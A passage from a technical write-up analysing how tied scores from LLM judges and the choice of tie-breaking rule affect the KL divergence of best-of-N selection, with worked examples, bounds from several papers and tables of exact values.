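where the top-level mass is the probability that one ordinary response gets the highest score that any response to the prompt can reach. That need not be the top of the judge's scale. On a prompt where no response can earn more than a 4, the ceiling depends on how common 4s are.

With continuous scores, the divergence is 1.568 nats for best-of-12 selection and 1.642 for best-of-13. The five-level judge's ceiling lies between these values, equivalent to about best-of-12.5. Adding candidates cannot raise the divergence above that ceiling, so someone who reports 5.9 nats of optimization for best-of-1,000 selection with this judge is describing a policy that the judge could not have produced.

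A selector that draws responses one at a time and stops at the first one scored 5 reaches the same ceiling with far fewer draws. This is Hilton and Gao's sampling procedure applied to a score threshold, so its divergence is exactly log 5 nats. Beirami and colleagues analyze such selectors and note that the average number of draws is one over the probability of meeting the threshold, which works out to five draws here. Best-of-64 selection under the five-level judge gives practically the same distribution of responses, because once one candidate scores 5, the remaining candidates can only add more 5s to the random tie-break.

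If a lenient judge gives 79% of responses the same top score, the divergence can't exceed log(1/0.79), or 0.24 nats, which is less than the formula gives for N = 3. Reversing the five-level judge's probabilities makes it strict, with only 5% of responses scoring 5, and raises the ceiling to log 20, or 3.00 nats. The exact divergence is then 0.580 nats at N = 4, 1.735 at N = 16 and 2.809 at N = 64. At N = 64, the formula overstates the divergence by 13% for the strict judge and by 97% for the original, even though two random responses are equally likely to tie under both.

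The ceiling can also be misleadingly high. In one of Beirami and colleagues' examples, there are five outcomes. The best has a probability of 1 in 10,000, and the other four are equally likely. The ceiling is log 10,000, or 9.21 nats, but a batch of ordinary size almost never contains the best outcome. At N = 100, the exact divergence is 1.41 nats, just above log 4 = 1.39 nats, which would be the ceiling without the best outcome. The formula gives 3.62 nats. The divergence stays near 1.39 nats until N approaches 10,000 and the best outcome starts to appear. In another example, the three best outcomes have probabilities of 1 in 10, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000, and the divergence rises in steps, leveling off after each one until N is large enough for the next better outcome to appear. A judge that almost never gives its top score would produce the same pattern, so the ceiling is close to a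 real selector's divergence only if N is large compared with one over the probability of the top score.

### How many candidates share the top score

Statisticians studied ties for first place long before anyone ranked the outputs of language models, usually with players in a contest instead of candidate responses. Daly (2025), in *Approximations for the number of maxima and near-maxima in independent data*, gives the full distribution of the number tied at the top, a result that Brands, Steutel and Wilms proved in *On the number of maxima in a discrete sample* (1994). In the notation used here, exactly m of N candidates share the highest score with probability

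C(N, m) · Σ_k p_k^m F_{k−1}^(N−m).

Each term of the sum is the chance that a particular group of m candidates all score k and the rest score lower. For the five-level judge at N = 4, there is a single winner 51.5% of the time, a two-way tie 31.6%, a three-way tie 13.8% and a four-way tie 3.1%. Setting m = 1 gives the earlier formula for a single winner.

The average number of candidates at the top is easier to derive directly. A candidate that scores k is among them if none of the other N − 1 scores higher, which has probability F_k^(N−1). Summing over levels and candidates gives Σ_k N p_k F_k^(N−1), which is 1.68, 3.43 and 12.8 for N = 4, 16 and 64. For large N, only the top level matters, and the average is N times the probability of that level.

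This count also explains the ceiling. At N = 64, the judge narrows the field from 64 candidates to about 13, and the tie-break picks one of those at random. At N = 1,000, the judge narrows it to about 200. In both cases the judge keeps the best fifth of the candidates, which gives a divergence of log 5 nats. Adding candidates enlarges the tied group without making the judge more selective.

In *Minimizing the probability of a tie for first place* (1996), Eisenberg and Stengle find the distribution of scores that makes a tie for first least likely, given a long scale and a fixed number of players, N. In this distribution, the share of players who score in the bottom fraction x of the scale is x^(2/N). With two players, this means using all scores equally often. With four, the share is √x, so half of the players score in the bottom quarter of the scale and only about 5% in the top tenth. With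 16, only 1.3% score in the top tenth. To avoid ties, a judge should therefore become stricter as N grows and keep most of its scale for telling apart the few candidates that might win. The LLM judges that tie most do roughly the opposite, crowding their scores near the top. However, a tie for first is not the same as a loss of quality, and this result does not cover whether the judge ranks the best candidates correctly.

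### Scales without a top

Some integer scores have no maximum. For example, a judge might count the correct facts in a response, and a longer response could always contain one more. *The Asymptotic Probability of a Tie for First Place* (Eisenberg, Stengle and Strang, 1993) studies how the chance of a tie changes as the number of players grows. A tie becomes certain only if the scores have an upper limit, and without one the chance may not settle on any value.

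In the classic case, each player tosses a fair coin until the first head, and the player who needs the most tosses wins. The scores follow a geometric distribution, with half of the players scoring 1, a quarter scoring 2, an eighth scoring 3 and so on. Doubling the number of players raises the top scores by one and otherwise changes almost nothing, so the chance of a tie depends on where the number of players lies between one power of two and the next. Kirschenhofer and Prodinger (1996), in *The Number of Winners in a Discrete Geometrically Distributed Sample*, show that as the number of players grows, the chance of a single winner keeps oscillating around 0.5/log 2, or 72%, and the average number of winners around 1/log 2, or 1.44.

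The single-winner probability keeps oscillating, but its upper and lower limits differ only in the fourth decimal place (Eaton, Godbole and Sinclair, 2018, *Competition between Discrete Random Variables, with Applications to Occupancy Problems*). In practice, about 28% of large coin-tossing contests end in a tie, however many people play.

The swings are much larger when high scores become rare faster than this. Suppose an average of μ players reach some score, many reach the score just below, and almost none reach the score above. There is then a single winner only if exactly one player reaches that score, which has probability μe^(−μ). This probability is largest at μ = 1, where it is 1/e, or about 37%. As more players join, μ grows from almost 0 to far above 1, so the single-winner probability rises to about 37% and falls back toward zero. The cycle then repeats with the next score up.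 Something similar happens when balls fall at random into boxes and the "score" is the number of balls in a box. *Oscillations for order statistics of some discrete processes* (2020) shows that with many boxes, the highest count is almost always one of two neighboring values, and which of the two is more likely keeps changing.

At the other extreme, ties for first disappear as the number of players grows if each score far up the scale is nearly as common as the one below it, according to *The asymptotic probability of a tie for first place*. Athreya and Fidkowski (2000) found the exact condition. As Eaton and colleagues summarize it, the probability of a single winner converges only if a player who reaches a score far up the scale almost always exceeds it, and the limit is then 1.

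The lack of a ceiling on scores affects the divergence much more than the ties themselves do. For scores that follow the coin-tossing pattern, the exact expression gives 1.794 nats at N = 16, against 1.835 from the formula, and the difference settles near 0.04 nats as N grows. More than a quarter of sets end in a tie for first, but the formula remains almost right at any N because the tied group stays small. Under the five-level judge, the tied group grows in proportion to N, so the random draw chooses among more and more candidates.

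### What the formula counts when scores tie

When scores are tied, the formula correctly gives the divergence of something other than the text.

Suppose the selector gives every candidate a random number U between 0 and 1, independently of its text, and settles ties in favor of the largest number. Each tied candidate is equally likely to have the largest, so this is just a random draw carried out in a particular way. Now give a response with score k the refined rank

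v = F_{k−1} + p_k U.

Level k occupies a stretch of length p_k between F_{k−1} and F_k, and U spreads the level's responses evenly over that stretch. The refined rank is therefore uniform between 0 and 1, so two candidates tie with probability zero. Gnedin, Kozieł and Sulkowska (2021) also break ties with random numbers in *Running minimum in the best-choice problem*, where someone sees numbers one at a time and must stop at the smallest. They do this to extend results for continuous distributions to discrete ones.

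The candidate with the highest refined rank v has the highest score and, among candidates tied at that score, the largest random number. Best-of-N selection with random tie-breaking is therefore the same as best-of-N selection by v. Since v never ties, the derivation of the continuous-score formula applies unchanged, and log N − (N−1)/N is exact. But v depends on both the response and its random number, so the formula gives the divergence for the pair.

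The KL divergence of a pair always splits into the divergence of one member and the average divergence of the other once the first is known. Here this means

log N − (N−1)/N = (divergence of the responses) + (average divergence of U, given the response).

One part is the exact divergence of the responses, Σ_k p_k w_k log w_k. The other part measures selection on the random numbers. A candidate that wins a 13-way tie has the largest of 13 random numbers, which averages 0.93, compared with 0.5 for an ordinary candidate. The selector discards this number after choosing, and the text doesn't depend on it, so the user gets a response no different from the others with the same score. Because this second part can't be negative, the formula never understates the divergence when ties are broken at random.

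If a judge gives every response a 3, best-of-64 selection returns a response with the same distribution as a single sample, so the exact divergence is zero. The formula still gives 3.175 nats, because it includes the effect of picking the largest of the 64 random numbers used to break the tie.

Beirami and colleagues' proof that the formula is an upper bound contains the same split, though they present it as algebra and don't mention tie-breaking. They write the gap between the formula and the exact divergence as a sum over outcomes. Each outcome contributes its probability under the best-of-N policy, multiplied by the KL divergence between the distribution of the winner's position within the outcome's stretch of ranks and a uniform distribution. Replacing outcomes with score levels shows how much random tie-breaking at each level contributes to the gap. For the five-level judge at N = 4,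 the gap is 0.073 nats, of which level 4 accounts for 0.056, level 5 for 0.011 and level 3 for 0.006.

Level 4 contributes most even though the winner usually scores 5, because ties are more common at level 4. When the best score in a set of four is 5, an average of only 1.4 candidates have it, so the random numbers rarely decide the winner. When the best score is 4, an average of 2.1 candidates share it. By N = 64, the winner almost always scores 5, and about a dozen candidates share that score. The gap is then 1.57 nats, practically all from level 5, which is about the divergence that best-of-12 selection on random numbers alone would produce. Beyond that, each doubling of N adds about log 2, or 0.69 nats, to both the formula and the gap, but nothing to the divergence of the responses.

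A finer scale shrinks the gap quickly if the judge really uses it. Suppose a judge uses d levels equally often and N is more than 2 but small compared with d. Inside each level, the winner's position is then only slightly tilted toward the top, and adding up the small divergences gives a gap of about

N(N−1)² / (24(N−2)d²).

With N = 4, the approximate gap is 0.030 nats for five levels and 0.0075 for ten, so doubling the number of levels cuts it to a quarter. The approximation holds even at five levels, where the exact gap is also 0.030. Balasundaram and Rameshwar found that, for one particular reward function and d equally likely outcomes, the distance between the best-of-N policy and the policy with the highest average reward under a limit on KL divergence also falls as 1/d². Neither result applies to a judge that gives most responses the same few scores.

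## Upper and lower bounds on the divergence

When a judge gives several responses the same score, random tie-breaking replaces their different density ratios with their average. This cannot raise the KL divergence, because x log x is a convex function. By Jensen's inequality, the average of x log x over several numbers is at least as large as x log x at their average. For the numbers 1 and 3, the average of x log x is 1.648, while 2 log 2 is 1.386. This gives a second proof that the continuous-score formula is an upper bound.

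Since w_k is the average of N u^(N−1) over the ranks at level k, Jensen's inequality gives

p_k w_k log w_k ≤ ∫ N u^(N−1) log(N u^(N−1)) du,

where the integral runs from F_{k−1} to F_k. The levels together cover the ranks from 0 to 1 without overlapping. Adding up the left sides gives the exact divergence, and adding up the right sides gives the full integral, log N − (N−1)/N. The two could be equal only if N u^(N−1) were constant within every level. For N above 1 it never is, so an integer judge always keeps the divergence strictly below the formula.

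The same argument shows that merging two neighboring levels lowers the divergence. If the five-level judge stopped distinguishing 4s from 5s, the exact divergence at N = 4 would fall from 0.563 to 0.412 nats.

### How far below the formula

The upper bound also holds for an average over prompts, since the formula has the same value for each one. Beirami and colleagues, who proved it for a model with finitely many responses, also bound the gap, meaning the formula minus the exact divergence, from both sides. If π(y) is the reference policy's probability of response y, then

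gap ≤ 2N(N−1) · Σ_y π(y)².

The sum is the probability that two independent draws produce the same text. The lower bound needs only ε, the probability of the single best response:

gap ≥ (1 − (1−ε)^N) · (log(Nε / (1 − (1−ε)^N)) − (N−1)/N) − (N−1)(1−ε)^N log(1−ε).

The right side is the best response's contribution to the gap. Every response contributes zero or more, so leaving out the others gives a lower bound. For large N, this bound approaches log(Nε) − 1, which grows without limit.

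Both results assume that every response has a unique reward, and with an LLM judge they fail if "response" means the text itself. Two draws of several paragraphs almost never match word for word, so the upper bound on the gap would be near zero, but the gap is 1.57 nats for the five-level judge at N = 64. The lemma behind the theorems also fails. If a thousand texts share a score level, it counts the level's whole probability, F_k^N − F_{k−1}^N, a thousand times. One of Beirami and colleagues' experiments also uses a reward that can tie, the negative of the response's length.

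The theorems still hold when applied to score levels instead of individual responses, because their proofs require only a finite set of strictly ordered outcomes with known probabilities. Under random tie-breaking, the divergence is the same whether computed over responses or score levels, so the bounds apply to both. For the five-level judge, the sum of squared probabilities is then the pairwise tie rate, 0.275, and ε is the probability of the top level, 0.20.

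| N | Lower bound on the gap | True gap | Upper bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.011 | 0.073 | 6.6 |
| 16 | 0.341 | 0.373 | 132 |
| 64 | 1.565 | 1.565 | 2,218 |

The upper bound is useless for the judges that Gondara and colleagues tested, which had at most ten effective levels. A KL divergence can't be negative, so the gap can't exceed the value of the formula itself, which is 0.636 nats at N = 4. The upper bound improves on that trivial limit only if the judge has at least 38 effective levels at N = 4. At N = 16 the judge would need at least 262, which is more than a 0–100 scale contains.

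The bound is loose because its proof replaces an average of log ratios with their maximum. Within a narrow level, selection on continuous scores would slightly favor the upper half of the ranks, so the log ratios are positive in one half and negative in the other, and they nearly cancel in the average. The bound on a level's contribution therefore shrinks with the square of the level's width, while the true contribution shrinks with the cube. For 101 equally used levels and N = 4, the true gap is about 0.00007 nats and the bound is 0.24 nats.

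The lower bound is nearly exact once N is large enough for the top score to appear in almost every set. It does badly before then. In Beirami and colleagues' example where the best of five outcomes has a probability of 1 in 10,000, the true gap at N = 100 is 2.2 nats, but the bound is practically zero. Including more levels repairs this. A level that covers the ranks from a to b contributes

(b^N − a^N) · (log(N(b−a) / (b^N − a^N)) − (N−1)/N) + (N−1)(b^N log b − a^N log a),

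and the sum over any subset of levels is still a lower bound. For the five-level judge at N = 4, adding level 4 raises the bound from 0.011 to 0.067 nats, close to the true 0.073.

The formula minus the lower bound on the gap is a tighter upper bound on the divergence, and computing it requires only N and the top-level mass. For the five-level judge, this bound is 0.626 nats at N = 4 and 1.494 at N = 16, compared with exact values of 0.563 and 1.462. Beirami and colleagues build their estimator from the same expression.

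### Mroueh's proof

Mroueh derives the upper bound from the data processing inequality. If two random quantities go through the same procedure, the KL divergence between the outputs is no larger than the divergence between the inputs. Rounding, summarizing or adding noise can hide a difference between the inputs but cannot create one.

The proof starts with a random number from an exponential distribution for each of the N candidates. A nondecreasing function T turns these numbers into scores with the judge's distribution. For the five-level judge, T converts the lowest 5% of exponential values into a 1, the next 10% into a 2, and so on. Because T never reverses the order of two numbers, it converts the largest of the N exponentials into the highest of the N scores. The divergence between the distributions of the largest exponential and a single one is log N − (N−1)/N. Applying T to both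 can't increase the divergence, so the divergence between the highest score and an ordinary score is at most log N − (N−1)/N.

The remaining step goes from scores to responses. Beirami and colleagues assume that each score belongs to only one response, which makes this step trivial because the score identifies the response. Mroueh considers this unrealistic and assumes only that some random procedure can turn scores back into responses. The same procedure must produce responses distributed like the reference policy when given ordinary scores, and like the best-of-N policy when given the highest of N scores. A second use of the data processing inequality then completes the proof.

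The assumption means that selected responses with a given score, say 5, have the same distribution as ordinary responses with that score. Breaking ties without regard to content satisfies this assumption, but picking the longest tied candidate doesn't, because it makes the selected 5s longer than ordinary 5s. If the judge also gives the same text the same score every time, the step from scores to responses leaves the divergence unchanged, because scoring the response recovers the score and the inequality therefore holds in both directions. The whole gap then comes from T, which maps many exponential values to one score.

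Data processing limits other measures of difference in the same way, and Mroueh lists bounds for several. One is the total variation distance, the largest change in probability that selection causes for any set of responses. At N = 4, its bound is 0.472. The five-level judge's actual value is 0.390, because selection raises the probability of a 5 from 0.20 to 0.59.

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) uses Mroueh's assumption to bound the Rényi divergence, a family of measures that can give more weight to large density ratios. The paper then uses that bound to derive an upper bound on how much best-of-N selection can raise the average reward when a few responses have extreme rewards. Under its conditions on those extremes, the upper bound on the increase grows only as a power of log N.

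### A bound from the number of ties

Data processing also gives an upper bound that depends on how many candidates share the highest score. Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation*, study soft best-of-N selection, which picks each candidate with probability proportional to exp(β · score). A larger β favors high scores more strongly, and ordinary best-of-N selection is the limit as β grows. They prove that the divergence is at most log N minus the average entropy of the selection probabilities. In the limit, T tied candidates each have probability 1/T, the entropy is log T, and the bound becomes

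KL ≤ log N − average of log T.

For ordinary best-of-N selection, the result follows from comparing two selectors that receive the same N candidates. One picks at random among the T candidates tied for the highest score, and the other picks at random among all N. Given the candidates, the divergence between the two choices is log N − log T. Each selector then discards everything except the chosen text, so the first returns a best-of-N response and the second an ordinary response. Discarding information can't increase the divergence, so the divergence between these responses is at most the average of log N − log T.

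| N | Exact divergence | Formula | Bound from ties | Bound from top-level mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.563 | 0.636 | 0.973 | 0.626 |
| 16 | 1.462 | 1.835 | 1.676 | 1.494 |
| 64 | 1.609 | 3.175 | 1.643 | 1.609 |

The bound from ties is worse than the formula in small sets and much better in large ones. As N grows, T approaches N times the top-level mass, so for the five-level judge this bound converges to log 5, as the exact divergence does. Phan and colleagues also prove that the bound never exceeds that limit by more than log 2, and their numerical search suggests that the largest excess is nearer 0.15 nats.

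An earlier bound for soft selection, from *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025), depends only on N, β and the range of the rewards. It rises to log N as β grows, so it is weaker than the formula for ordinary best-of-N selection. Phan and colleagues compared it with their own bound on a toy model with eight possible outputs. Moving the high rewards from common outputs to rare ones made the exact divergence much larger, and their bound followed it closely. The earlier bound stayed the same because the range of the rewards had not changed.

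### Judges whose scores vary between runs

An LLM judge can score the same response differently each time, as Kwok and colleagues found when they evaluated one pair 100 times. The sum Σ_k p_k w_k log w_k is then still the exact divergence between the distributions of the selected score and an ordinary score, but it is only an upper bound on the divergence between the distributions of the selected response and an ordinary response.

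The extreme case is a judge that outputs random integers regardless of the text. Suppose it gives scores of 1 to 5 with the probabilities of the running example. The highest of four scores is still a 5 with probability 0.59, and the score distributions diverge by 0.563 nats. But a response's score is independent of its content, so the selected response has the same distribution as a single draw, and the divergence between the response distributions is zero. Mroueh's assumption holds even here, because the procedure that turns a score into a response draws from the reference policy whatever the score is.

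Most noisy judges lie somewhere in between. If P(k | y) is the probability that the judge gives response y a score of k, the response's density ratio under random tie-breaking is the average of the levels' ratios,

Σ_k P(k | y) w_k.

Suppose half of a model's responses are good, and a pass/fail judge passes 80% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. Half of all responses pass, so at N = 4 the density ratios are 1.875 for a pass and 0.125 for a fail. A good response's ratio is then 0.8 × 1.875 + 0.2 × 0.125 = 1.525, and a bad one's is 0.475. The divergence between the selected and original response distributions is 0.145 nats, less than a third of the 0.459 nats between the corresponding score distributions.

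Adding candidates doesn't remove this effect. As N grows, the divergence between the scores approaches log 2, or 0.693 nats, but the divergence between the responses approaches only 0.193 nats. The second limit is lower because, with enough candidates, the selector almost always returns a response that passed, and a fifth of the passing responses are bad. A score histogram doesn't show this gap, because a reliable judge that passes exactly the good half would produce the same histogram.

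### What selection can do to one behavior

A selector can return a response with some property only if at least one candidate has it. If an ordinary response has the property with probability a, all N independent candidates lack it with probability (1−a)^N. The selected response therefore has it with probability at most

1 − (1−a)^N.

In *Integral Probability Boundaries*, Kulynych and Asoodeh (2026) prove this bound for best-of-N selection with random tie-breaking, and show that no smaller bound is possible when scores never tie. The bound also covers any measure that gives each response a value between 0 and 1, such as partial credit on a test, with a as the average value. Applying the bound to the absence of a property gives a minimum for how often selected responses have that property. For example, if 90% of a model's answers are correct, best-of-16 selection returns a correct answer at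 least 0.9^16, or 18.5%, of the time even with the worst possible judge, because all 16 candidates are correct that often.

For rare behaviors, this is far more informative than the KL divergence. A behavior with a base rate of 1% can reach at most 14.9% under best-of-16 selection. The usual limit based on the KL divergence comes from Pinsker's inequality, under which no probability can rise by more than the square root of half the divergence. For the same behavior, that limit is 97% with the continuous-score formula and still 86% with the five-level judge's exact divergence.

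Random tie-breaking lowers the limit further. At N = 16, selection with the five-level judge makes no response more than 4.86 times as likely, so the 1% behavior can't exceed 4.9%. At N = 64, the general bound is 47.4%, but with this judge and random tie-breaking the behavior stays at or below 5%. Even if every response with the behavior scores 5, a random tie-break is equally likely to pick any of the other tied 5s, which make up 19% of ordinary responses. On a graph of the highest possible selected probability against the base rate a, ties replace the smooth curve 1 − (1−a)^N with straight segments that meet it only at the boundaries between score levels.

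The largest increase that the general bound allows at any base rate equals Mroueh's limit on the total variation distance. For N = 4, this increase is 47.2 percentage points, from a base rate of 37% to 84%.

### The upper bound for any selection rule

Kulynych and Asoodeh's proof for tied scores relies only on the selector keeping one of N independent draws, not on the scores. The limit on behaviors therefore holds for every rule that does this, and it implies that the continuous-score formula is an upper bound on the KL divergence for every such rule.

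To see why, take any rule and line up the responses from the highest density ratio to the lowest. Let a be the share of the reference policy's probability covered so far, and let r(a) be the density ratio at that point. The first share a of the line is a set of responses with base rate a, so the rule selects from it with probability at most 1 − (1−a)^N. Best-of-N selection with continuous scores reaches this limit exactly at every a, with the density ratio s(a) = N(1−a)^(N−1). With all integrals running from 0 to 1,

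KL = ∫ r log r da ≤ ∫ s log r da ≤ ∫ s log s da = log N − (N−1)/N.

The first inequality holds because log r never increases along the line and s puts at least as much probability near the start as r does, so the average of log r under s is at least as large as its average under r. The second inequality holds because ∫ s log(s/r) da is a KL divergence, which can't be negative.

The formula is an upper bound even for judges that the earlier proofs don't cover. A judge that compares pairs may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and then no set of scores matches its preferences. Without scores, there are no levels to average over, and Mroueh's function T doesn't exist. The upper bound holds whether the selector runs a tournament, shows the judge all the candidates at once or asks a person to choose. It also holds for noisy judges and for every tie-breaking rule, including content-based ones. The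 tighter bounds from the tie rate, the top-level mass and the number of ties don't hold in all these cases, because they depend on how the selector chooses among tied candidates.

For a selector that can stop early, N must be the largest number of draws it can make. The selector that draws until it finds a score of 5 makes five draws on average, but its divergence is 1.609 nats, about twice what the formula gives for N = 5. The formula's value for N = 5 does not apply because this selector has no fixed limit and sometimes makes dozens of draws.

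### When candidates are not independent

The formula can fail as an upper bound if the candidates depend on one another, even when each has the reference policy's distribution on its own. For example, if a sampler drew one candidate from each quarter of the ranks, the best of the four would always come from the top quarter, and the divergence would be log 4, or 1.386 nats, instead of 0.636. The chance that at least one of N candidates has a property is never more than N times its base rate, so no density ratio can exceed N and the divergence can't exceed log N. Such dependence can therefore add at most (N−1)/N to the formula's value, which is always less than one nat.

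No such limit exists when later candidates are revisions of earlier ones, because revisions aren't sampled from the reference policy. Suppose a model solves a hard problem in one of a million first attempts, but solves it half the time after reading a critique of its previous attempt. If a selector keeps one of four successive attempts and returns a solution half the time, the distribution of selected responses diverges from the first-attempt distribution by at least 6.2 nats. With four independent samples, the formula gives 0.636 nats, and the selected response would be a solution at most four times in a million.

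The bound also fails when selection happens in stages. In blockwise best-of-N selection, the model writes N versions of the next block of text, the judge picks one, and the model continues from there. Beirami and colleagues prove that the divergence is at most the formula multiplied by the average number of blocks. For example, if a response consists of ten fair coin flips, and a judge that prefers heads chooses between two versions of each flip, each selection adds 0.131 nats, for a total of 1.31. The limit is 0.193 nats for a single best-of-2 selection between complete responses and 1.93 for the blockwise selection. Although the judge sees only two versions at a time, its ten choices together select one of 1,024 possible combinations.

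## How the tie-breaking rule changes the divergence

A tie-breaking rule affects which of the top-scoring responses the user gets, but not how often each score wins. The selector always keeps a candidate with the highest score in the set, so with four candidates and the five-level judge, the winner has a score of 5 in 59.0% of cases, whether ties go to the first candidate, the longest or a random one.

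The KL divergence therefore splits into two parts. Suppose a response with score k is s times as likely among winners with that score as among ordinary responses with that score. Its density ratio is then w_k · s, where w_k is the factor by which selection changes the probability of level k as a whole. The log of a product is a sum, so averaging over the winners gives

KL = Σ_k p_k w_k log w_k + Σ_k p_k w_k D_k,

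where D_k is the KL divergence between winners with score k and ordinary responses with score k. This is the chain rule for KL divergence, and it applies here if the judge always gives the same text the same score. The first sum is the level divergence, which depends only on N and the score probabilities. The second is the within-level divergence, the average of D_k over the levels, weighted by how often each one wins.

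A content-blind tie-break, such as a random draw, ignores the text of the tied candidates. Winners with a score of 5 then have the same distribution as ordinary 5s, so every D_k is zero and only the level divergence remains. A content-based tie-break, such as keeping the longest candidate, makes D_k positive. Because D_k can't be negative, a random draw gives the lowest divergence of any rule that keeps a top-scoring candidate. The continuous-score formula gives the upper limit for any rule. At N = 64, the choice of tie-break can raise the total from 1.609 nats to as much as 3.175.

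### Keeping the first tied candidate

Most code has no explicit tie-breaking rule, because the function that finds the maximum already picks one of the tied candidates. The argmax functions in NumPy and PyTorch return the position of the first highest value, and Python's built-in max returns the first highest item. Sorting candidates from lowest to highest with Python's sorted and taking the last one selects the last tied candidate instead, because sorted keeps equal items in their original order.

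If candidates stand in the order in which the model drew them, keeping the first is equivalent to choosing at random. The proof follows one by Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, which describes a way to train a model to imitate its own best-of-N policy. They find a response's probability of winning by adding up the positions at which it could first appear. The same count works for scores. A response with score k at position i wins if the i − 1 candidates before it all score lower and the N − i candidates after it score k or less. Adding this probability over all positions gives the density ratio,

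Σ_i F_{k−1}^(i−1) · F_k^(N−i),

with i running from 1 to N. Each term is F_{k−1}/F_k times the previous one, so this is a geometric series. Its sum is (F_k^N − F_{k−1}^N)/(F_k − F_{k−1}), and because F_k − F_{k−1} is p_k, this is exactly the w_k of a random draw.

For a response that scores 5 in a set of four, the terms are 1, 0.8, 0.64 and 0.512, which add up to 2.952 as before. The terms decrease because earlier candidates win ties. Under the five-level judge, the first of four candidates wins 42% of the time and the last only 13%. This advantage doesn't affect the distribution of the winning text, because independent draws have the same distribution at every position. Keeping the last tied candidate gives the same result by symmetry.

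Sessa and colleagues assume that no two responses have the same reward, and add in a footnote that "any arbitrary strict ordering" can break ties. Their formula doesn't need this assumption if ties go to the first candidate, because it uses only the probability of scoring lower and the probability of scoring no higher. A similar formula in *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (2024) does need it, because it replaces the probability of a tie with the probability of drawing the same text again, which is close to zero for long responses. Under the five-level judge with N = 4, that formula's probabilities would add up to 0.515 instead of 1, because it would count only the sets with a single top scorer.

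The paper breaks ties using a fixed order over all strings, such as alphabetical order. The formula is then correct for a selector that breaks ties this way, but that selector has a higher divergence than one that keeps the first candidate drawn.

### When "first" depends on the text

Picking the first tied candidate is no longer equivalent to picking one at random if a candidate's place in the list depends on its content. For example, argmax keeps the shortest tied candidate if a program sorts candidates from shortest to longest before scoring them, or the most likely one if it sorts them from most to least likely.

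This can also happen without an explicit sort. When a server generates 64 responses in parallel at about the same speed, short ones finish first, so a program that adds each response to a list as it arrives produces a list ordered by length. In Python's asyncio library, the order can depend on whether the program calls gather, which returns results in the order of the requests, or as_completed, which yields them in the order they finish.

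The effect is smaller when the order only partly reflects length. Suppose the 64 candidates arrive in two batches of 32, each sorted from shortest to longest. The first top-scoring candidate is then usually the shortest of about six top-scoring candidates in the first batch, instead of the shortest of about 13 overall. Under the five-level judge, the within-level divergence is 0.89 nats, compared with 1.57 for a single sorted list and zero when the candidates are kept in the order they were requested. A time limit that discards slow responses causes a different problem, because the remaining candidates no longer follow the reference policy's distribution.

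Order also matters when candidates are not independent draws. *Task-CoEvolve* (2026) searches for better versions of an agent's harness, the software that connects a model to its tools and tasks, and breaks ties in favor of the earliest version. Later versions use feedback from earlier ones, so early and late versions differ systematically. In a baseline that scored versions on 7% of the validation tasks, 13 to 16 of 60 versions tied for the highest score. Breaking ties in favor of the latest version instead did not change the ranking of the methods.

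### Tie-breaks that use the text

A content-based tie-breaking rule changes the divergence most when it puts all responses with the same score in a strict order. The score and the rule together then rank all candidates without ties, so if no single response is likely to appear twice, the continuous-score formula is exact again, this time for the responses themselves. The within-level divergence is the formula's value minus the level divergence, as shown here for the five-level judge.

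| N | Level divergence | Within-level divergence | Total | Share from the tie-break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.563 | 0.073 | 0.636 | 12% |
| 16 | 1.462 | 0.373 | 1.835 | 20% |
| 64 | 1.609 | 1.565 | 3.175 | 49% |
| 1,000 | 1.609 | 4.299 | 5.909 | 73% |

These figures are the same whether the rule orders tied candidates by length, quality or the alphabet. Even an alphabetical rule can change which answer is returned. Suppose a prompt asks a yes-or-no question, 10% of the responses that score 5 begin with "Yes", and no other opening comes later in the alphabet. A rule that keeps the alphabetically last candidate then returns a "Yes" whenever at least one top-scoring candidate begins with it. At N = 64, this happens 73% of the time, although the judge gives the other top-scoring candidates the same score.

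If the longest candidate wins ties at N = 64, the winner is the longest of 12.8 responses with a score of 5 on average, which is roughly best-of-13 selection on length. Exactly 13 tied candidates would give a within-level divergence of log 13 − 12/13, or 1.642 nats. The true value is slightly lower, 1.565 nats, because the number of tied candidates varies from set to set. Half the time, the winner is among the longest 5.4% of all responses that score 5. If the lengths of those responses are normally distributed with a mean of 300 words and a standard deviation of 80, the average winner has about 430 words. Choosing the shortest candidate instead would give the same divergence and an average of about 170 words.

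The tie-breaking rule can also make a rare behavior common. Suppose 1% of ordinary responses contain long, unnecessary warnings, and these are the longest 5% of the responses that score 5. With random tie-breaking, best-of-64 selection returns one of them 5% of the time. If ties go to the longest response, the rate rises to 47.4%, the highest that best-of-64 selection can produce for any behavior found in 1% of ordinary responses.

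**Model likelihood.** Keeping the tied response with the highest probability under the reference policy gives a total divergence of 3.175 nats at N = 64, the same as keeping the least likely one, as long as every text is rare. The divergence is lower only if some text is common enough to recur. For example, if the most likely text that scores 5 has a probability of 5%, the selector returns it in 96% of sets, and the total is 2.84 nats. Long texts usually have a lower total probability than short ones, so this rule also tends to favor short responses unless it averages the log-probability over the tokens.

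The JETTS benchmark by Zhou and colleagues provides some indirect evidence that likelihood is useful for breaking ties. Its ten candidates for each question include the model's greedy response, produced by taking the most likely token at each step. On the benchmark's scale, always keeping the greedy response scores 0, the best possible selection scores 1, and a random pick averages −0.193. When a judge ties all ten candidates, keeping the greedy response would therefore usually be better than picking at random. However, the divergence formulas don't cover this rule, because the greedy response is not an independent draw from the reference policy.

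A second judge with few score levels breaks only some ties. Each pair of scores then acts as a finer level, to which the formulas for random tie-breaking apply. For example, if a second judge passes half of the responses that score 5, the top-level mass falls from 0.20 to 0.10. At N = 64, this adds 0.68 nats to the level divergence of 1.609 nats, and the increase approaches log 2 (0.69 nats) as N grows. If the second judge's scores are random and unrelated to the text, using them to break ties adds no divergence.

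*LLM-as-an-Improver* (2026) uses secondary criteria in a similar way. Its selector compares the top two candidates directly, in both orders, and counts "soft" criteria only when the scores on the "hard" ones are close. Close scores need not be equal, so the soft criteria can overturn a small lead as well as break ties.

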